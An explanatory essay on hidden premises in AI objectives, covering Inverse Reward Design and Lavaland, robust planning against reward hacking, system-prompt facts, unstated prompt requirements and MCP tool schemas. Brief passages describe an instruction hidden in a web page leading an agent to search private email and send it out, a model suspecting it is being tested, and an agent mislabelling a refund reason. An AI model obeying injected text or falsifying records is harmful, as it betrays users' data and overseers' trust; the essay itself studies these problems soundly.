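Suppose instead that the design world had offered a three-step shortcut across one lava cell and a safe path of four steps, and that the designer could have written either lava weight but wrote 0. With β = 1, she would do so with probability 0.73 if she didn't mind lava and about 0.0001 if she did. From even odds, the probability that she minds would fall to about 1 in 5,900, so the same written reward that was no evidence in the earlier design world would be strong evidence in this one.

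In the deployment world, the robot can take a direct 4-step route that crosses one lava cell, or an 8-step detour.

| Route | Reward if lava weighs 0 | Reward if lava weighs −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally picks the direct route. One that plans for the worst case picks the detour, because the direct route could score −14 and the detour scores −8. A robot that maximises its average reward also picks the detour if it gives the −10 weight a probability above 0.4, since the direct route is then worth less than −8 on average. With a prior of 0.3, it would walk into the lava even though it made no mistake in its inference. Because the evidence can't determine which weight is right, the robot's choice depends on its prior or its attitude to risk.

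A reward's zero point is usually arbitrary. Moving it makes no difference to a robot that maximises its average reward, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses. Suppose the robot scores each route relative to the direct one. The direct route then scores 0 under both candidate rewards, while the detour scores −4 if lava is harmless and +6 if it isn't. The detour's worst case is now −4 and the direct route's is 0, so the robot crosses the lava.

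Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average feature counts from the design world, and a quantity based on all available trajectories. The design-world average worked best, probably because their two worlds were similar. In the small case, that average also preserves the detour, because a reference path without lava has the same value under both candidates.

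Another way around the problem is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available result. The direct route's largest possible regret is 6 and the detour's is 4, wherever the zero point lies, so this rule favours the detour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to training, where an adversary looks for the environments in which an agent's regret is largest. They assume that the reward is reliable in those rare environments, and cite Inverse Reward Design as a reason to doubt that assumption.

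### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The design world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the deployment world was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took its reward literally with robots that used one of the two approximations and planned for the worst case, and measured how often each kind entered lava.

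In the first condition, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had never considered what weight to give lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in the design world, so a reward could rely on either. In deployment, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A robot that followed its reward literally could head straight for the lava if that reward relied on the sensor that read lava as a target. The inference treats a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely, so worst-case planning sends the robot to a target that both sensors identify. In both conditions, the robots that used the inference entered lava less often.

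Two harder conditions replaced the lava indicator with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended scores were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The results resembled those of the simpler tests. The robot had no concept of lava, but some rewards that fitted the familiar terrains gave lava's unfamiliar numbers a very low score, and worst-case planning took those rewards into account.

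In the other condition, a classifier labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target, and the cell would then earn the target's reward.

At each step, the robots assumed whichever candidate reward was worst for that step. This is more pessimistic than assuming one bad reward for a whole route, but it worked better with a limited sample of candidates. For each dangerous terrain, the sample needs only one candidate that penalises it, and this can be a different candidate for each terrain.

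These experiments show that the mechanism works on small maps, but they don't show how well it infers what people mean, because no human designer wrote the rewards. In the two simpler conditions, the researchers picked the rewards at random.

### What the inference takes for granted

The method replaces some hidden assumptions with others, the first being that the record of the design world is accurate. A mistake in that record can be worse than having no record. If somebody wrongly lists the lava shortcut among the designer's tests, the robot will be almost certain that she doesn't mind it crossing lava, because she didn't mention lava. For the refund agent, the shop would have to record the delivery times, currencies and reopening habits its engineers had in mind, and few engineers write these down.

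The candidates must also include the true reward or something close to it. After the website redesign, the refund agent's written reward gave 0.70 for brushing customers off and 0.675 for careful service. Suppose the agent also considers a candidate that rewards problems actually solved, which gives 0.50 for brushing customers off and 0.65 for careful service. The two rewards were identical in the design world, so the designer's choice of the written one is not evidence against the other. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore chooses careful service, and one that plans for the average case does too if it gives the candidate a probability above one in seven.

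This works only if somebody has made "problem solved" a feature the agent can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example from Lavaland. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward, and the inference would fail.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) doubts that such a reward always exists. It criticizes inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, in which an AI system is uncertain about a person's goals and learns them by interacting with that person. If some human values can't be put on a common scale, the person has no single true utility function, so it is a mistake to model the system as uncertain about which function is the true one. The objection applies equally to the weights w*, though it is weaker for a delivery robot than for a system that has to weigh honesty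 against kindness. *The Specification Trap* also warns that a system can change its environment so much that a reward inferred before the change no longer applies.

The robot must also judge the designer's skill correctly. In the lava shortcut example, lowering β, the robot's estimate of her skill, from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability that she minds lava from 1 in 5,900 to about 0.36. The model also treats her errors as independent, but real designers are more likely to repeat the same kind of mistake, such as overlooking conditions that never occur in their own office.

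Finally, a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar terrain whether it holds lava or a pot of gold. In a world full of new but harmless things, it may accomplish very little, and its owners will be tempted to switch the caution off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions instead.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) explains why a single written reward reveals so little about what its designer wants. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that the reward ignores whether a flight is overnight. The reward shows which flight she likes best in that set but not how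 she ranks the others, and that ranking matters when the available flights change.

Their remedy is to have her choose between a few rewards at a time. One question offers two rewards that ignore stopovers, the first leading to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but if she chooses the second, she shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. In simulations with artificial designers, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions were enough for robots to do better in new environments than they did with full Inverse Reward Design. The method also needs less computation, because Z(w) only has to cover the rewards in the question.

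A system can also choose which world the designer should consider next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats each revision of a reward as evidence of what the designer wants in all the worlds tested so far. The system then proposes the world in which the designer's next revision would be most informative. In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a car that had to merge into another lane. Rewards written for the proposed worlds led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than rewards written for random worlds or for worlds with the heaviest traffic. One informative world was a road with only two other cars, which a simple measure of difficulty would have rated as easy.

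If a designer discovers a missing feature, He and Dragan's method can add it and reinterpret all her earlier rewards. But the system can only propose worlds that its generator can produce, so if the generator doesn't include lava, those worlds won't prompt anyone to think of it. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development worlds include everything the car will meet in deployment. *CRED* (2026) has the same limit. It also varies the environment to learn reward weights, but asks people to compare trajectories instead of writing rewards.

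Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply the Bayesian idea to language models. They infer a distribution over rewards from a model's outputs, since the objective it learned in training isn't written down. When the candidate rewards differ on a prompt, the auditor knows not to rely on the inferred objective there. Their main test used a model trained to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The method takes its features from a fixed neural network, so it also needs those features to be the right ones.

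### Planning against every reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning but replace the designer's choice with a statistical condition. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy visits. The agent then looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable reward that meets this condition. After rescaling the rewards, it maximises

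r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. When r is close to 1, the agent mostly follows the proxy. When r is low, it pays a heavy price for unfamiliar behaviour.

The lava problem also appears in the mathematics, because the correlation places no limit on rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits. The worst possible reward there is therefore arbitrarily bad, which in theory keeps the agent away. But the agent has to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is, and Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with an earlier method still entered some unvisited regions because the network making the estimate was undertrained.

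They tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and language-model training, and it gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. However, they excluded runs that entered unvisited situations from those scores and separately reported how often such situations occurred. The scores therefore provide little evidence about lava-like cases.

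To reduce excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features. This variant did worse when the evaluation included features that were missing in training. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy omitted political costs, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. Restricting the candidates makes an agent less cautious, but it again assumes that the designer thought of every feature that matters.

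### How much a designer would have to convey

All these methods try to get more out of limited evidence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much evidence would be enough, if a designer fixes the objective in advance and a very capable agent then maximises it. The central theorem gives a minimum:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. The threshold V† is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. V̄ is the best average an agent could achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to anyone's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the safe threshold is from those results when both are treated as probabilities. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer among arbitrary ones.

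The remaining quantity, p, depends on the environments the agent might face. For each outcome, the paper takes the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about in each environment, then averages over the environments. The largest of these averages is p. If p is one in a million, the designer needs something like a contingency plan with a million entries, because if the designer described only one safe outcome, the agent probably couldn't reach it.

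If the designer knew the environment exactly, and so knew which outcomes were possible, p would be 1 and the plan would need only one entry. A hidden premise about the world lets her omit the entries for worlds where that premise is false. This makes the objective short enough to write, but leaves the agent without guidance when the premise stops being true.

Whether the minimum is impossibly large depends on the numbers. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so a p of one in a million requires about 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but supplying it through human comparisons would take at least 4 million of them, since each choice between two outputs carries at most one bit.

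The paper suggests a far larger figure for a coding agent that runs a company's software, estimating terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than fully describing one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to identify one. The argument that the burden is impossible therefore works only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

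The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The paper argues that the burden stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. Human preferences probably have more structure than this, since someone who doesn't want a robot to destroy itself in lava probably doesn't want it to destroy itself in acid either.

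*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proposes two ways to reduce the risk. The first is to limit the agent's capabilities, though this also limits how useful it can be. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information there is a proxy that improves on uninformed behaviour if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The second is to keep updating the objective after deployment, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of, so that the designer needn't cover every possible world in advance.

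The agent may also learn from the state of the world. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state in which an agent starts work carries information about what they want. For example, an intact vase in a busy house suggests that the residents want it intact, even if the robot's reward doesn't cover vases.

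## Premises inside a system prompt

Unlike a reward function, a system prompt can state facts, such as that sofas take six weeks to arrive, alongside its instructions. The model also has general knowledge from its training, so it might ask when the sofa arrived before refusing a refund. But the prompt's author still relies on many facts she leaves out, either because she never thought of them or because the model already seemed to act on them. The facts she writes down are no longer hidden, but they can become false, and the model may keep acting on them.

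Few outsiders can study the prompts of commercial products. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. For each current Claude model, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Updates to the published prompts also don't apply to the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software, so a shop that built its refund agent on the API would have to write its own prompt. The published text also leaves out the tool descriptions, which rely on facts of their own.

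Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English, includes the version of 9 November 2026. The facts in that version fall into six groups, and the refund agent's prompt would depend on facts from the same groups.

| Subject | Example from the Claude Opus 5 prompt | How the refund agent's prompt could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date and recent events | A notice about export controls | An extended Christmas returns offer stays in the prompt until March |
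| The user | An adult, unless something suggests a minor | Somebody other than the buyer writes about an order |
| What the product can do | A list of apps and models | The prompt offers exchanges after the shop has stopped making them |
| Tools and files present | A warning that a file may be missing | A customer mentions a photo of the damage, but the upload failed |
| Outside services | An eating-disorder helpline | The courier moves its claims page |
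| The model's default behaviour | A list of words to avoid | A new model no longer asks for an order number unprompted |

### Facts that Anthropic wrote down

The prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and has a slot for the current date. Claude can use the two dates to estimate how old its knowledge is. A slot is safer than a date typed by hand because software can update it for every chat.

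Some later events concern Claude itself, and users are likely to ask about them. A notice in the prompt explains that Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Willison (2026), the notice is meant to keep Claude from answering incorrectly about these events. The notice also says that Claude knows of them only from this text and that things may have changed since. Claude should look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest that people check Anthropic's site. If the government imposed new controls, the notice would be out of date, but this advice would give Claude a reason to doubt it.

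An earlier prompt, for Claude Opus 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had been inaugurated in January 2025, giving the exact date. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had learned the fact in training because its reliable knowledge extended to January 2026. The shorter prompt therefore relies on the premise that the model already knows who is president, and using it with the older model could bring the error back. The Opus 5 prompt has a more general rule for officeholders, which tells Claude to give its latest information, mention that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. Nobody has to rewrite this rule after an election, but it gives the user a less definite answer.

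Outside services can change too. The prompt instructs Claude to direct people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders rather than to NEDA's, which has closed permanently. Web pages recommending the old helpline probably appear many times in the model's training data, so the prompt needed an explicit correction. The replacement could also close. The prompt calls for up-to-date resources in general, but this recommendation, unlike the export-control notice, carries no warning that it may be out of date.

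The prompt also sets defaults for things Claude can't see. Claude treats the user as a capable adult unless it suspects it is talking with a minor. But for content directed at a minor, the prompt forbids Claude to fill gaps with assumptions that make a request seem safer than it is as written. Between July and October, Anthropic added a rule about children's medicines. If a parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both, and if it can't find the product's label, it shouldn't give a dose from memory. The rule applies only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child.

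Two further lines correct mistakes Claude could make about the conversation. Claude should check that a file is present even when the user's message implies that it is, because the user may have forgotten to upload it. And since users can switch models during a chat, an earlier message that names a different model or knowledge cutoff may still be accurate. Without this second line, Claude could reasonably assume that it had written all the earlier replies and "correct" one that was right. Claude can also wrongly assume that it lacks a tool, so the Opus 4.7 prompt told it to search for a suitable one before concluding that it didn't have access to something.

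Instructions about style often rely on facts about the model. The Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison guessed that Anthropic removed the line for 4.7 because the new model no longer overused those words, but the line is back in the prompt for Opus 5. Such an instruction can become necessary again when the model changes.

Anthropic revises the prompt often, and the three published versions for Opus 5 show facts going out of date. The list of current models changed between July and October and again in November. Another passage covers users who chose a Fable model but got an answer from Opus 5 because safeguards redirected their question. Anthropic updated this passage in November to mention Fable 5.2 but left in a July remark that the situation is "very recent". It also left in a quote from a blog post that calls Opus 5 the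 company's "next-most-capable model", although the prompt now lists a newer Opus 5.5. These leftovers probably do little harm.

### When a model rejects the date

Anyone who states a fact in a system prompt also assumes that the model will accept it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted it was still 2024, the last year in its training data. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it accused him of trying to trick it and pointed to supposed signs that the evidence was AI-generated. He then realised that he hadn't switched on its search tool. Once he switched it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

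Users had noticed a similar problem with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reported that the model gave the right date in Google's chat app but gave it as May 2024 in AI Studio, a product for developers. Another replied that the chat app provides tools for finding the date. A developer who moves an unchanged prompt from one product to another can therefore lose a fact that the first product made available. A wrong date can also cause other errors. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that a Gemini model in a coding tool added invented links to a website, then explained that it had taken 2026 for the future.

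Even a stated date and a working search tool didn't always solve the problem. In February 2026, a user who read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning found that the model often treated real news as satire, a simulation or a forecast. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but in its reasoning it described the search results as signs of an alternate reality. In another case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. Its answers were usually reasonable, so someone who read only those would have missed the problem.

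Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by calling crabs fictional. A true statement about 2026 may look just as unlikely to a model whose knowledge ends in 2024. Google suggests telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. But a model that accepts everything in its context is easy to deceive, so Anthropic's prompt tells Claude to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic. A prompt's author wants the model to trust the prompt more than it trusts the user, but neither Karpathy's test nor the February examples suggest that Gemini 3 reliably did this.

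The correction can also become false. Prompting advice for a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, included a line reminding it that the year was 2025. From 1 January 2026, any prompt that still included that line gave the model the wrong year. Researchers can look for a model's belief about the year in its internal activity, but a prompt's author usually sees only the model's answers.

### Stated and unstated requirements

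The shop's engineers may never tell their agent to be polite, because every model they tried was polite. Their prompt then relies on the model being polite without instruction. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, and whether they still do after an update.

They chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as mentioning visas or keeping an explanation under 500 words. The 60 requirements came from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in sample outputs. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements and omitted the other 10, in a rotation that included every requirement equally often. Automated checks, most of them run by another language model, determined whether each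 output met each requirement. A person who reviewed a sample agreed with the model's judgments 95.6% of the time.

The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, probably because the models' training includes general habits such as opening with a summary.

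The models did worst on conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases, such as a warning about bad weather. They reliably met only 22.9% of these without instruction. Conditional requirements are also the closest to the hidden premises in the refund agent's case. Someone who pictures a domestic holiday won't think to ask for visa advice, just as engineers who pictured quick deliveries didn't plan for late sofas. Developers' own prompts offered little help. Only 14.3% of the requirements taken from them were conditional, against 40% of the whole set, and the models reliably met 65.2% of all the requirements from these prompts without instruction.

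Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left a requirement's success rate unchanged or improved it. But the success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the August 2024 version of GPT-4o replaced the one from May, product descriptions were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who hadn't written this requirement down probably wouldn't have tested for it either.

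The obvious remedy is to state every requirement, and the paper tests this too. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. The paper's headline drop of 19% comes from the Llama 3.3 result. Some requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. The models met other requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

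### Whether the results hold for newer models

These models are old, as the versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. Yang and colleagues repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning, where the models reliably met only 25.1% of unstated requirements. Large regressions were again nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3% against 2.3%). The success rate for stated requirements fell from 95.0% to 78.5% as their number rose from 1 to 19. Yang and colleagues also report that the results held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that is another 2025 model.

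More recent studies have tested parts of the result. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. A program checked each essay and passed it only if it obeyed every rule.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% |
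| 80 | 0% | 2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 19% drop, which is an average over individual requirements. Some decline is also inevitable when one mistake fails the whole answer. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently with the same probability, its 75% pass rate at 20 rules would imply 98.6% per rule, and pass rates of 56% at 40 rules and 32% at 80. The actual results were well below that. The extra rules only required or banned particular words, so they were not individually harder, though fitting dozens of required words into one essay does get harder.

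Few real prompts ask for 80 things in every answer. The refund agent may have a rule about sofas and another about gift cards, but most customers will trigger neither. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each rule applied to one section. When the number of rules per section stayed the same, adding rules elsewhere in the document affected frontier models only mildly, while smaller models kept getting worse. The frontier models weren't as robust when all the rules applied to the whole text. Evidence from prompts written for real agents is less reassuring. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey, describes a test called AgentIF in which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of such prompts. The models had the most trouble with complicated rule structures and tool descriptions.

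Newer studies also examine updates, though they don't compare stated requirements with unstated ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while breaking answers that were correct before, and that no single warning sign predicted which answers would break. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Newer versions got many judgments wrong that older ones had got right. In this task, for nearly all model families, that happened much more often with a rubric-based prompt, which states explicit criteria, than with a simpler one.

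The newer work supports the claims that long lists of rules have drawbacks and that updates carry a general risk. The claim that unstated requirements regress twice as often still depends mainly on results from 2024 models.

### Too little and too much

An author who leaves a premise out may not find out for a long time. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer must read to have a chance s of noticing a missing requirement:

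N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r·v·n)

Here r is the share of cases to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and n is the chance that the reviewer notices a violation. Suppose 5% of the shop's orders arrive late, the agent mishandles half of them and the reviewer notices half of the mistakes. The reviewer would need to read 239 conversations for a 95% chance of noticing the problem at least once, and would have to start again whenever the model changed.

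Running the same prompt several times is an easier check, but it can fail to reveal missing details. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and collected ten answers to each. For 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved identically, so the answers gave no sign that the task allowed other readings. Rewording a prompt doesn't supply missing facts either. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points, and that automatic prompt optimisers didn't close the gap.

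Giving a model a fact late may help less than giving it at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one message at a time. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, partly because the models guessed the missing details early and then relied on those guesses. The models tested are now old, and the results don't show how well current agents infer unstated constraints.

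Adding facts to a prompt can also mislead a model, even when the facts are true. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 47 programming problems where a less precise prompt consistently gave better code. In some of them, a stated limit on input size led the model to attempt a clever but buggy optimisation. When the prompt omitted the limit, the model wrote a simpler program that worked.

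Someone also has to keep every stated fact up to date. If a prompt contained 40 facts and each had a 2% chance of becoming false in any month, four or five would be false after half a year. Correcting the text may not be enough if the model is still working from output it produced under the old version. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), changing the requirements of programs that a model had written broke something that had worked before in 4 of 24 programs with the fullest specifications, and in 2 of 24 with each of the two less complete kinds. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, and the damage was shallower with the fullest specifications, but the results don't suggest that more detail makes later changes safer.

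Yang and colleagues suggest stating only the requirements that a particular model needs in its prompt. Their search program tried different subsets of the 19 requirements and measured how well the model met all 20. On Llama 3.3, it improved average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. This eases the overload but ties the prompt more closely to the model, since each omission relies on that model's default behavior. Companies can't always keep the model they tested. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer-service system with 5.3 million chats a month whose developers had to choose a new model and adapt the prompt to it.

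Sometimes an author can avoid the choice by rewriting a rule so it no longer depends on the doubtful fact. "Refunds are allowed within 30 days of delivery" is only two words longer than the shop's original rule, and it works however long a sofa takes to arrive. The agent then needs each order's delivery date, which it can get only through its tools.

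## Premises inside tool schemas

The 30-day refund limit runs from delivery, so the refund agent calls one tool to look up the delivery date and another, issue_refund, to pay. It never sees the code behind them. It knows each tool only through its schema, and the schema's author can leave facts out just as a prompt's author can. Tools also add a premise that prompts don't have, that the code that runs is the code the schema describes.

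Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July announcement of a new version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### From the tool list to the payment

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a host is the application that runs the model and contacts servers for it. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a refund goes through these steps:

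1. The host sends a tools/list request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which lists the arguments and their types.
2. The host shows this information to the model.
3. The model returns a tool name and arguments, for example issue_refund with an order number and an amount of 40.
4. The host may ask a person to approve the call.
5. The host sends the name and arguments to the server in a tools/call request. The server's code runs and returns a result or an error.

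A host can reuse its copy of the tool list for as long as the server allows, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Reusing the copy assumes that the tools haven't changed. Servers should announce changes, but only subscribed hosts receive the announcements.

When the model writes the amount, it also has to assume a unit. Suppose version 1 of issue_refund reads amounts in whole euros and version 2 reads them in cents. Both schemas give the type as "number", so both versions accept either of these calls for a €40 lamp:

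| Call | Version 1 pays | Version 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amount 40, written for version 1 | €40 | €0.40 |
| Amount 4000, written for version 2 | €4,000 | €40 |

A rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order would stop the €4,000 payment but not the 40-cent one. After the 40-cent payment, the agent would receive a success message and tell the customer that the money was on its way.

A schema's author can give the unit in the description, but software can't check it there. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns the text "72°F". In another, the temperature is a plain number and only the description gives the unit, Celsius, so a host can confirm that the value is a number but not that it is in Celsius.

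If the model omits an optional field, it relies on a default. For example, issue_refund may have an optional field for where to send the money, and pay the customer's original card if that field is omitted. The schema can list this default, but the server's code applies it, and nothing in the protocol ensures that the listed default matches the one in the code.

A closed list of permitted values relies on the assumption that every case fits one of them. Suppose issue_refund requires a reason and accepts only "damaged", "late" or "wrong item". A customer who has changed her mind may be entitled to a refund, but none of the three applies. The agent can refuse a valid claim, or it can choose "damaged" and make the courier look careless in the shop's records.

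Most tool descriptions leave such facts out. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65.19% of their descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. Another 27.75% included constraints, such as input requirements, and 7.00% included security restrictions or warnings about misuse. Descriptions of individual arguments included constraints more often (77.21%), though one constraint doesn't fully explain what an argument means.

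### Hints and contracts

Since March 2025, a server has also been able to attach four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour.

| Annotation | Question | Default | Answer for issue_refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | No, it moves money |
| destructiveHint | Can it destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | Arguable, since it adds a payment that may be hard to recover |
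| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Only if the server recognises repeats |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Yes, it contacts a payment company |

If a tool's author provides no annotations, worst-case defaults apply. Hosts can use the annotation values to decide whether to ask for confirmation or retry a failed call, and how carefully to examine the output.

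The question about repeats matters when a connection fails after the agent has sent a refund, leaving it unclear whether the customer has been paid. If the server ignores a second identical call, the agent can safely try again. But a customer who returns two identical lamps from the same order, a week apart, is owed two identical refunds. A server that ignores every repeat would withhold the second, so the author who answers "yes" also assumes that nobody makes the same valid claim twice.

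"Outside" has no fixed meaning either. It can refer to anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond one computer, depending on where the server runs.

According to the Model Context Protocol's blog post on annotations, the protocol's designers disagreed about whether annotations were useful at all. A server can describe a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls the annotations hints, requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

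The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. If an untrusted server warns that a tool is destructive, the warning changes nothing for a strict client, which already treats the tool as destructive by default. If the hint is reassuring, the client can't rely on it. An untrusted hint can therefore affect only clients that don't apply the defaults strictly. Such clients exist, according to the blog post, so a warning may still help some users. With a trusted server, such as one the shop runs itself, a hint can save people from approving every harmless lookup.

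The post also distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce a condition. A safeguard that works only when an annotation is true needs a contract, enforced by the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. For example, the shop shouldn't rely on idempotentHint to prevent double payments. It could give each claim its own number and have the payment system refuse to pay the same number twice, which would also let the customer with two lamps receive both refunds.

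Even an accurate annotation covers only one tool. A tool that searches email is fairly safe on its own, but the risk rises if the same agent can read web pages written by strangers and send messages. An instruction hidden in a web page could then lead the agent to search private email and send out what it finds.

### Valid calls that change meaning

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates repositories, with an optional field called "private". In version 1.3, leaving this field out created a public repository. SamMorrowDrums (2026) explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that automated workflows could therefore publish code by accident. From version 1.4, leaving the field out creates a private repository, and the schema states this default.

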